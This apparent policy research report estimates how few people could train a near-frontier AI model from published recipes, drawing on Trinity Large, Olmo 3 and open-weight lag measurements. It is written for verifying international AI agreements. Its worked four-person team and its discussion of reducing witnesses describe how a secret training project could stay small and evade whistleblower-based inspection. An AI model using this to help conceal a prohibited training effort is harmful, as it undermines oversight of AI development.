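# The smallest team that can train a near-frontier AI model from published recipes

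## Why the size of a training team matters, and how a model is trained

A training team is the group of people who do the technical work of making an AI model. At the best-known laboratories, these teams have hundreds of people, but much of what they know is now public. Some developers publish finished models for anyone to download, and some also publish recipes, which explain how they built a model and sometimes include the settings, data and code. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now write a good part of the software. It is therefore unclear how few people could train a near-frontier model, meaning one that trails the best existing models by no more than a stated number of months.

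Team size matters for plans to limit AI development by international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of one, but no such agreement is in force. The closest equivalent in October 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed on 29 September. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, these do not seem to go much beyond what leading developers had already promised. If states did sign a binding agreement, a party might break it in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes three kinds of possible violator: a state with hidden data centres and good security, an established AI company, and academics or others with modest resources. They would have very different numbers of skilled people available.

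Inspectors could look for the computer chips or for the people, but looking for chips has limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced, and that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further work. By its analysis, a secret facility with 100,000 top-end chips would be difficult to hide, but nobody could rule one out with full confidence.

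Looking for people relies instead on large groups being bad at keeping secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage in this approach, and note that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people. They say that how well a whistleblower programme works "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices". A violator can make disloyalty less likely by vetting and monitoring its staff. Reducing their number is harder, because the work takes a certain amount of labour, so the smallest workable team sets the minimum number of possible witnesses. Inspectors would be much better placed if that minimum were 300 people than if it were 15. Baker and colleagues expect automation to lower the number, though they think some people would remain as managers and data-centre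 staff.

### What happens in a training run

The terms are easiest to learn from a single run. Three firms made the model Trinity Large. Arcee AI led the project, Prime Intellect managed the computers and DatologyAI prepared the data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the work from start to finish.

Training starts with text, which a program called a tokenizer cuts into tokens, fragments that are often a word or a piece of one. The model handles language only as a sequence of these tokens. Trinity's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and averages a little under five characters of English per token. It groups digits in threes from the right, splitting 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, so that the splits always fall at the same decimal places, which helps with arithmetic. The training text for Trinity Large was 17 trillion tokens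 long. DatologyAI chose the material and also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having language models rephrase web pages.

The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens. Trinity Large has 400 billion of them. In a conventional design, every parameter is used in the arithmetic for every token, so a bigger model takes proportionally more computation to train. Trinity avoids most of this computation by using a mixture-of-experts design. Of its 60 layers, 54 each contain 256 separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks four of them to work alongside one that is always on, so each token uses only 13 billion parameters, about 3 per cent of the total.

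The arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so engineers divide the model and the data among a cluster, a large number of GPUs joined by a fast network. The Trinity cluster had 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication, and the total FLOP in a training run measures how much computing it took. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For Trinity Large, that comes to 6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because GPUs differ in speed, analysts measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used earlier model, that would match it.

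An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used in training, so eight of them at full speed would complete 10^21 FLOP in a day and a half. In an analysis of two large published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, reported by Scher, around half of the algorithmic innovations came from experiments smaller than that. Training a large model takes far more computation. Trinity's 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy 2,000 H100s for more than a week at peak speed, and a real cluster takes considerably longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

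The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Before the large run, the Trinity team trained two smaller models, with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens each. These served as products and as trials of the data, design and software. At each step of the large run, the cluster processed a batch of about 100 million tokens, and later 134 million. The model predicted each next token, the software computed the loss (a number for how wrong the predictions were), and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusted each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. The run used 17 trillion tokens, which works out to about 140,000 steps. The mix of text shifted in three phases from general web pages towards more code, mathematics and science.

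During a run, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, along with other data needed to restart the run. If a machine fails, the team resumes from the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since. Developers can also use checkpoints to test a half-trained model or to begin any later stage of training. The Trinity team, for example, trained its final pretraining checkpoint further on about 117 billion tokens of long documents so that the model could handle much longer inputs.

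Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The stages that make it useful are called post-training. In one of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples that pair a request with a good response. Trinity's examples came from public collections, prompts that people wrote, and synthetic instructions from stronger "teacher" models. Many of the coding examples were full records of an AI agent editing a program, running it and reading the test results.

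Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model makes many attempts at a task instead of imitating example answers. A scoring rule or a second model grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The Trinity team used automatic checks where a task allowed them, such as whether an answer had the required format, and a grading model elsewhere. Both stages ran on the same 2,048 GPUs as pretraining.

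Teams evaluate a model throughout training and run a full set of tests at the end. The Trinity base model got 44 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with five solved examples in its prompt. The post-trained version got 63 per cent, but only 24 per cent on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils. Sirovatka and colleagues call the post-trained model a preliminary release because pretraining took most of their time on the cluster and allowed only a light post-training phase.

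### Three ways to count a team

Claims about how many people built a model often mix up three numbers. The first is the number of training staff, who prepare the data, write and run the training code, keep the cluster working and test the result. The second is the number of people the organisation employs, including lawyers and sales staff. The third is the number of people who know the project exists, whoever employs them.

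The number of people who work on a project can differ greatly from the number who know about it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts peak employment on the Manhattan Project at nearly 129,000, including administrators, military personnel and construction workers as well as researchers. Most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb. A secret AI project could instead be known to more people than it employs, since a chip dealer or an official at the power company might know about a cluster without working for its owner. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which its owner would probably need one of a few specialist contractors to build.

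Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that accounting for everyone who could know a given fact is extremely difficult, and much harder than accounting for all of the world's most advanced AI chips. The training staff are a better place to begin, because the tasks in a training run are known and we can ask how many people each one takes.

Even so, the published figures rarely give the training staff alone. The usual evidence is the list of contributors in a technical report, and Baker and colleagues counted the names for three well-known models:

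| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

They warn that the companies did not define "contributor" in the same way. The lists probably leave out people who build and maintain data centres, employees of suppliers and much of the product staff. The GPT-4 figures also exclude Microsoft, which designed and managed the computing infrastructure. On the other hand, some of the people listed may have done little of the training work.

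Trinity Large shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. Its report names 66 people: 23 individual authors, 13 additional contributors at Arcee and 30 at DatologyAI. The team numbers 23 if only the individual authors count and 66 if everyone does. Three of the 30 at DatologyAI are listed under "leadership", but leaving out the DatologyAI group altogether would be wrong, because without its work there would have been no training data. From here on, "team" means the training staff, including those at partner firms who did part of the technical work, unless a sentence gives another count.

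### Four routes to a near-frontier model

The size of the team also depends on its starting point. Pretraining from scratch means going through all the stages described above, beginning with random weights, as the Trinity team did. Building on open weights means downloading a published model and training it further. An insider's unproven account, summarised by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, accuses a team at Huawei of doing this with Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Building on stolen weights is technically the same, except that the starting model is one its owner never released and may therefore be stronger than any available for download. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights.

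Distillation is easy to combine with the other three routes, and developers who pretrain from scratch often use it at some stage. Trinity, for example, was pretrained from scratch, but some of its fine-tuning data came from stronger models that other people had trained.

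## What counts as near the frontier

Each of these routes can produce a strong or a weak model, so a claim about a small team means little unless it includes how good the team's model was. The frontier is the capability of the best AI models at a given date. Whether a model counts as near it depends on how many months behind it may be, which tests are used and how the months are counted.

### A fixed level and a fixed lag

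A developer can aim to match a fixed model, such as the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, or to stay a fixed time behind the frontier. To stay four months behind, it must match whatever the leaders had four months ago, and that target keeps moving. The claim that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 is about matching a fixed model. Even if it is true, those people might be unable to keep up with today's leaders.

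Compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, show that matching an older frontier model takes much less compute than keeping up with the current leaders. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published 21 months later, in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as much, and it scores higher on Epoch's index of general capability (133 against 126). But DeepSeek could not stay close to the leaders with the same amount of compute. Its V4 Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3, and still trailed them.

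Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models (those with private weights) keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### Turning test scores into months

Test scores rank models but do not show how far apart they are in time. To measure that lag, analysts find when the frontier reached the same score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) defines the lag of a model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

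The rule needs one score that covers many abilities, although different models have usually been tested on different benchmarks. Epoch produces such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by fitting it to results from many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, builds a similar scale and explains the mathematics in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Its method treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

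On the ECI, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158. The scores are uncertain, sometimes by several points. Kimi K2.6's range is 148 to 159.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used the ECI to estimate for Epoch AI how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these trials. The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

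The 5 per cent rule favours the open models. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew to six months. By this stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score, with 153.5, on 18 November 2025.

Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Leading closed labs also do not always release their most capable models, so the measured frontier may be below the real one.

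### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks alone. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

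The best open-weight model UK AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that the narrower gap may not last, since the comparison does not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

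GLM-5.2 is a useful check on the measures themselves, since several analysts have tested it. CAISI published its own evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in the same month. The lag for this one model runs from a little over three months to almost seven:

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
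| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All four areas tested (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Estimates for a single model vary so much that a change of a month or two between successive estimates may come only from the choice of tests.

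The newest figures are a little higher. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of the ECI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* repeats this as a gap in "intelligence", but the figure covers only cyber skills. The same article reports Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. It suggests that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightens its chip rules and American laboratories make distillation harder. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured a general gap that large for the newest models.

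### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level falls are much further apart than the estimates of lag. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put the fall at about 3 times a year. An Epoch AI estimate from December 2025 is about 6 times a year. In the same month the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for "catch-up" progress. The simplest way to see how much they disagree is to apply each rate to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the three and a half years to October 2026:

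| Yearly fall in compute | FLOP for GPT-4's level, October 2026 | Time on 2,000 H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 2.4 days |
| 6 times | 4 × 10^22 | 5 hours |
| 16 times | 1 × 10^21 | 9 minutes |
| 60 times | 1 × 10^19 | 5 seconds |

The last two rows are not believable as forecasts, which shows that a catch-up rate describes the period soon after someone first reaches a level and should not be compounded over several years.

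The analysts disagree partly because they measured different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which captures improvements in pretraining. Scores on broad tests also rise with better post-training, so they will usually show a faster rate of improvement.

The starting point matters more, because a catch-up estimate begins with the first model to reach a level, and that model may have used more compute than it needed. Epoch speculatively estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-5 came out a month later, scored higher, and by an equally speculative estimate took about an eighth as much. If a later model matched both, the factor by which it reduced compute would look about eight times larger measured from Grok 4 than from GPT-5.

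Besides benefiting from efficiency improvements, followers can learn from a stronger model's outputs. They can also tune to public tests, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Even if the compute needed to reach a given score fell 60-fold a year, that would explain only about a sevenfold saving over that period.

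None of these rates makes a fixed lag easier to keep over time. Suppose the compute needed to reach any given level falls by a factor of r each year, and that L years ago the leader used F compute to train its best model. Matching that model today takes F / r^L. For a developer that always stays four months behind, L is always a third of a year, so the discount stays at about 30 per cent if r is 3 and about 75 per cent if r is 60. As F grows, the compute the follower needs grows in proportion.

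This would change if an agreement stopped everyone from advancing the frontier. F would stop growing while L increased every year, so the compute needed to match the best existing model would fall, as it has for GPT-4. A secret project would need fewer chips each year, and probably fewer people to run them.

### Three hard cases

A model can lead on one benchmark and trail on others. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) on tests by the evaluator Arena. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. When British and American government testers then tried it on cyber tasks, it performed significantly below the most recent leading models, according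 to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither result shows how Kimi K3 ranks overall, because each covers only one kind of work.

Tuning to public tests is harder to spot, because the model may do well on many of them at once. The usual check is to compare results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* did this and found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models "almost by a factor of two". Tuning does not explain all of that difference, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can make a model look worse than it is.

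DeepSeek's own scores for V4 Pro disagree with an official evaluation by CAISI. By DeepSeek's results, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes mostly from the tests used. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, including by 97 per cent to 92 on one modelled on an American school competition. It lost by 44 to 60 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another language, and by 46 to 63 on a private set of abstract puzzles. On CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

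CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it had the results, which makes it less likely that the American agency chose tests to suit American models. It also ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain its results. GLM-5.2 also did worse in CAISI's testing than its developer's claims suggested. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

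### The working definition

In this report, a near-frontier model is one that, when finished, performs at least as well as the best model that outside evaluators could have tested eight months earlier. Someone other than the developer must run the tests, which must cover several kinds of work and include some questions the developer has not seen. Eight months is CAISI's figure for V4 Pro and the top of the four-to-eight-month range in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The definition includes the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026 on most measures but excludes a model that only matches GPT-4.

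When a developer's own scores are the only evidence, the lag is at least as long as those scores imply. If an agreement ever stops the frontier from advancing, the eight months should be counted back from the date it stopped. Otherwise, a secret model as good as the best in the world would seem to fall further behind every month.

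## The jobs a training run cannot do without

Training a near-frontier model involves eight jobs: preparing the pretraining data, choosing the architecture, writing the code that spreads training over many GPUs, running the cluster, preparing the material for post-training, running post-training, evaluating the model, and running the software that serves it. One engineer may do three of these jobs, and a large laboratory may put thirty people on one of them, so the team size depends on which jobs one person can combine.

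The best-documented example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published in 2025 with its data, code and training logs. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 1,024 Nvidia H100s.

### What each job involves

Preparing the pretraining data comes first. Someone gathers text, removes what is useless and decides how much of each kind to keep. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that started with 252.6 billion web documents. Their filters removed pages that were very short, repetitive or not in English, which left 38.7 billion. About two-thirds of those were exact copies, and removing these and the near-copies left 9.7 billion, less than 4 per cent of the original. Filtering cost only about $11,300 in rented computing. Choosing what to keep was the skilled part, and the team tested its choices by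 training small models on different mixtures. A small model trained on web text in its natural proportions made larger errors on mathematics than one trained on the team's mixture (0.72 bits per byte against 0.62).

Intuition is a poor guide to choosing training data. The model-hosting company Hugging Face warns in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide it wrote after training its own 3-billion-parameter model, that scientific papers can make a small model worse because the writing is so specialised. If nobody selects and cleans the data, the GPUs spend much of their time on duplicates and website boilerplate.

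The architecture job is to decide the model's shape and size and the main settings of the run, such as the number of layers, the batch size and the number of training tokens. The team does this through small trials before the large run. Hugging Face advises teams never to change a working design without testing that the change helps, though some improvements found in small trials disappear at full size. A team that follows a published recipe can skip most of this job. Moonshot AI, for example, started Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's published architecture. Hugging Face expects that a team with a good data mixture could probably get a decent model by training an existing design unchanged.

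Next, the team needs code that divides the model and each batch among the GPUs and combines the results at every step. Several free packages do this, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which has about 93,000 lines of core code, and the newer TorchTitan, which has about 7,000. Someone still has to adapt the package to the model and the cluster, and doing it badly slows training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained at about 41 per cent of the GPUs' peak speed. At half that efficiency, its 47 days of pretraining would have taken about three months.

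Errors that do not stop the run are more dangerous than slow code. Hugging Face describes how a bug in the code that split its model across GPUs quietly damaged training. Much of the experience needed to avoid such problems is now free to read, but it was expensive to gain. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, the company spent more than six months on an earlier manual and ran over 4,000 experiments on up to 512 GPUs.

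Running the cluster means setting up the machines and storage, assigning GPUs to each task, and finding and replacing parts that fail. The job lasts as long as the training does, including nights and weekends, which makes it hard to staff. The Olmo 3 team lost time to cluster problems even with five people on the job. One post-training stage, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers, needed about 18 hours of computing for a full set of trials but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The reinforcement-learning runs that followed took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems.

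Post-training needs people to prepare the material and people to carry out the runs. The material includes example answers and reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with a way to score the model's attempts. Without it, the team has only a base model. The person carrying out the runs has to find settings that work, and Ettinger and colleagues say theory is little help. For the first stage they tried four learning rates (how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step) at the same time, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They could finish post-training in about nine days because they had already worked out their methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

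The team needs an evaluator throughout the project, because every choice about data or architecture depends on comparing two models. Without one, the team would be choosing between data mixtures more or less at random. The comparisons are difficult because small trial models score no better than chance on many tests, and noise can hide small improvements. Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 scores from 70 existing models and grouped together the tests that rank models in the same way. They then looked for measures that already work on small models.

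The last job is to provide the serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers. Even a secret project with no users needs it, because the model must generate a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a 7-billion-parameter variant of Olmo 3 with a different kind of layer. Two optimisations in the serving software sharply lowered its test scores until the team turned them off. One had probably introduced small rounding errors that built up as the model processed a long text. Turning it off slowed the model, and the team projected that generating the attempts for one reinforcement-learning run, at lengths of 32,000 tokens, would take 920 hours instead of 690, although later fixes recovered much of the speed.

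### How many people each job has taken

Some technical reports list contributors by role, so the people on each job can be counted. The table does this for Olmo 3 and for K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model. *K2-V2* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's core team by role. Mid-training is a short phase on harder material at the end of pretraining. Each row counts a person once, even if their name appears under several headings in that row.

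| Job | Olmo 3 (67 authors) | K2-V2 (23 core contributors) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 19 | 12 |
| Architecture and training code | 14 | 8, including cluster operation |
| Cluster operation | 5 | Counted in the row above |
| Mid-training data and post-training | 31 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 23 | 9 |

The rows add up to far more than the number of people, because many people did several jobs. On Olmo 3, 32 of the 67 authors appear under more than one heading, and two appear under six. Evaluation is the job that people most often combine with another. Of Olmo 3's 23 evaluators, 17 also did something else, as did all nine of K2-V2's. Data skills also carry over from one stage to the next. In *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a later project with many of the same people, eight of the eleven who prepared pretraining data also prepared post-training data.

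The same person rarely does two of the other jobs. Olmo 3 had 29 people working on training methods and infrastructure for pretraining or post-training, and only one worked on both stages. The five who ran its computers had no other role. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on a South Korean model, lists two people responsible for computing infrastructure, 18 model engineers and 20 data engineers, and no name appears twice.

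Neither Olmo 3 nor K2-V2 was near the frontier when it came out, so these figures are better evidence of how the work is divided than of how many people are needed to train a near-frontier model. The organisations that trained them also had no reason to keep their teams small. Olmo 3's 67 authors built two sizes of base model and several post-trained versions of each, along with new datasets and tools for other researchers.

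Merrill and colleagues give a better idea of how much one person can do. One of the 22 authors ran the pretraining, the mid-training and the extension to longer inputs, sped up the training code, and helped fix the serving software. A colleague built the job-launching system and helped run the pretraining, and an employee of Lambda, which supplied some of the computers, provided support during training. The team also reused Olmo 3's pretraining data, so it did not have to collect its own.

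Hugging Face's estimate is lower than any of these counts. The company thinks two or three people with enough computing could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, and a team would need a few more for each additional area, such as post-training or other languages. This is an experienced team's opinion, and Hugging Face doesn't break it down by job. When Hugging Face trained its own model, it already had a large web dataset and its own training software from earlier projects.

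### Why author lists mislead

An author list can overstate how many people a training run needs. Olmo 3 lists anyone who contributed directly to the models, to related products such as datasets, or to their release, and seven of its authors appear under mentorship, programme management and strategy. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes business and compliance staff, as well as people who have since left, marked with an asterisk. Some Olmo Hybrid authors worked on mathematical proofs about what the new kind of layer can compute, which a team copying the design would not need. Someone who did essential work may also have spent only two weeks on it, and the lists don't give hours.

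The same lists leave out people whose work the models depended on. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) thanks seven supporting teams but names only their leaders. Merrill and colleagues thank four more people for support while the model trained on Lambda's computers. The people who wrote the free software packages hardly ever appear, although without their work the team would need to be larger.

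Who counts as an author rather than a helper also varies between papers. *OLMo* (2024), on the first model in the series, thanks six people who became authors of Olmo 3 nearly two years later, two of them for discussions and feedback and four for practical help. Three of those four are among the five people who ran Olmo 3's computers. The fourth is an author of Olmo 3 but is back in the acknowledgements for Olmo Hybrid. Changes in headcount across these three projects therefore come partly from the rules for authorship.

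DeepSeek's contributor lists don't show which job each engineer did. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) puts the technical staff under a single heading, "Research & Engineering". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025) lists data annotators and business staff separately but still does not divide the engineers by job.

An author list can therefore name more or fewer people than worked on the training. Lists with roles are more useful because they at least show which jobs were done by the same people.

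### A worked example: 2,000 GPUs

Suppose a team trains a large model on about 2,000 GPUs, twice as many as Olmo 3 used and about as many as Trinity Large. It copies a published architecture, uses free software and does no new research. Another organisation runs the building and the power supply, and its employees do not count as training staff. The table first lists a separate specialist for each job, then combines jobs wherever one person has done both on a real project.

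| Job | When it is busiest | One specialist each | After mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Before the large run | 1 | Person A |
| Evaluation | Throughout | 1 | Person A |
| Architecture and scaling | Before the large run | 1 | Person B |
| Distributed-training code | Before and during pretraining | 1 | Person B |
| Cluster operation | From set-up to the end | 1 | Person C |
| Post-training data and environments | During pretraining | 1 | Person D |
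| Post-training runs | After pretraining | 1 | Person D |
| Serving software | Before and during post-training | 1 | Person D |
| **Total** | | **8** | **4** |

Person A handles both data and testing, as did five of K2-V2's nine evaluators. The data job is mostly finished when pretraining starts, which leaves time for testing the model as it trains. Person B's jobs overlap more, but copying an architecture leaves few decisions to make, and Olmo 3 treats the two jobs as one area of work. Person D has the heaviest load, though 12 of the 16 people who worked on Olmo 3's post-training methods also prepared the data, and one Olmo Hybrid author worked on both post-training and serving software.

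This table is not a plan that anyone has carried out, since every project described above had at least 22 people.

Four is the number of skills to cover. A team of that size would have no backup when someone is ill or a fault occurs overnight.

Two further mergers are possible but harder to defend. Persons B and C could be the same engineer, since K2-V2 lists training code and infrastructure under one heading. But both jobs are busiest during pretraining, when hardware and software faults can look alike and someone has to work on each. Persons B and D could also be the same, since two of K2-V2's eight training engineers also worked on fine-tuning. But then 2,000 GPUs would sit idle after pretraining while that person worked out the post-training methods.

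Hugging Face's two or three people fit this table quite well. Persons A, B and C do the pretraining work, and D is the first of the "few more" for post-training.

### Is there a floor?

The case for a minimum team size has three premises. Some jobs must be done at the same time, a team with one specialist per job fails if any specialist leaves, and a person working alone has nobody to catch their mistakes.

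A training run requires less simultaneous human work than it seems. Much of what runs in parallel is computing, and one person can start four trials at once, as the Olmo 3 team did with its learning rates. Someone has to watch the run and the hardware during pretraining, but most other jobs can be done one after another if the team accepts a delay. That delay matters to a developer trying to stay within eight months of an advancing frontier. If an agreement had stopped the frontier from advancing, a secret project could take an extra half-year without falling further behind, so a smaller team would be workable.

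Depending on one person for a job is risky, but it does not rule out a small team. DeepSeek has kept releasing strong models while researchers left, presumably because others could take over their work. A team of four would have no such replacements. Still, Olmo 3's largest model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, and all four people may well stay that long. A government that had to succeed would probably add one or two people as cover, and each would be another possible witness.

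The need for a second person to check the work is the strongest of the three premises. Faults such as Hugging Face's silent bug can go unnoticed, and someone who tested Olmo Hybrid with the wrong serving settings could have concluded that the model was bad. A person who both writes the code and judges the results may miss the same fault twice. In the team of four, person A tests what person B trains, so a serious fault should at least show up as a disappointing score. More people would not guarantee that someone catches it, since Hugging Face had a full team and still restarted a run after a trillion tokens. AI agents may also take over some of the checking. They could already write training scripts and monitor jobs when Hugging Face published *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025). The premise is a strong argument against a team of one, but it does not show that three people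 would be too few.

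## Small teams that trained large models

The four-person team in the worked example is hypothetical. The best-documented real case of a small developer training a very large model is Arcee AI, the San Francisco firm that led the Trinity Large project. News reports usually say that 30 people trained the model in 33 days for $20 million. Those figures come from the company and exclude much of the work.

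### How a fine-tuning firm came to pretrain

Mark McQuade started Arcee in 2023 to adapt other developers' open models for large companies. He and two colleagues described Trinity Large's development to Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*. Many American customers would not use Chinese models, and Meta, the main American source of open models, was pulling back, so the firm decided to pretrain its own.

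Arcee had little experience to build on. Its fine-tuning work had needed only 64 H100s, and it released its first pretrained model, with 4.5 billion parameters, in July 2025. It immediately began planning Trinity Large for release in January 2026.

The team saved time by doing little research of its own. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Lambert that they spent about two months choosing an architecture, mostly by looking for published ideas that a reputable laboratory had already tried. They picked the Muon optimiser, for example, because Moonshot AI had just released a strong model trained with it. Lambert, who has worked on the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, replied that the institute would have wanted serious evidence from its own trials first. Arcee also adapted published DeepSeek designs for Trinity's arrangement of experts, the method that spreads tokens evenly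 among them and part of the tokenizer.

The two smaller Trinity models served as rehearsals. Atkins said that each trained on 512 Nvidia H200s, the smaller for a little over 30 days and the larger for about 45. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the B300s used for the large model are roughly twice as fast as the previous generation, which includes the H200. Adjusted for that difference in speed, the two rehearsals together took about a quarter as much GPU time as the main run.

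The main run took 33 days on 2,048 B300s. Atkins told VentureBeat that the older chips could have done it in two to three months, but by then competitors would have moved on to a new generation of models. Early attempts at the run collapsed during the first ten days, and the team made six changes at once before training settled down.

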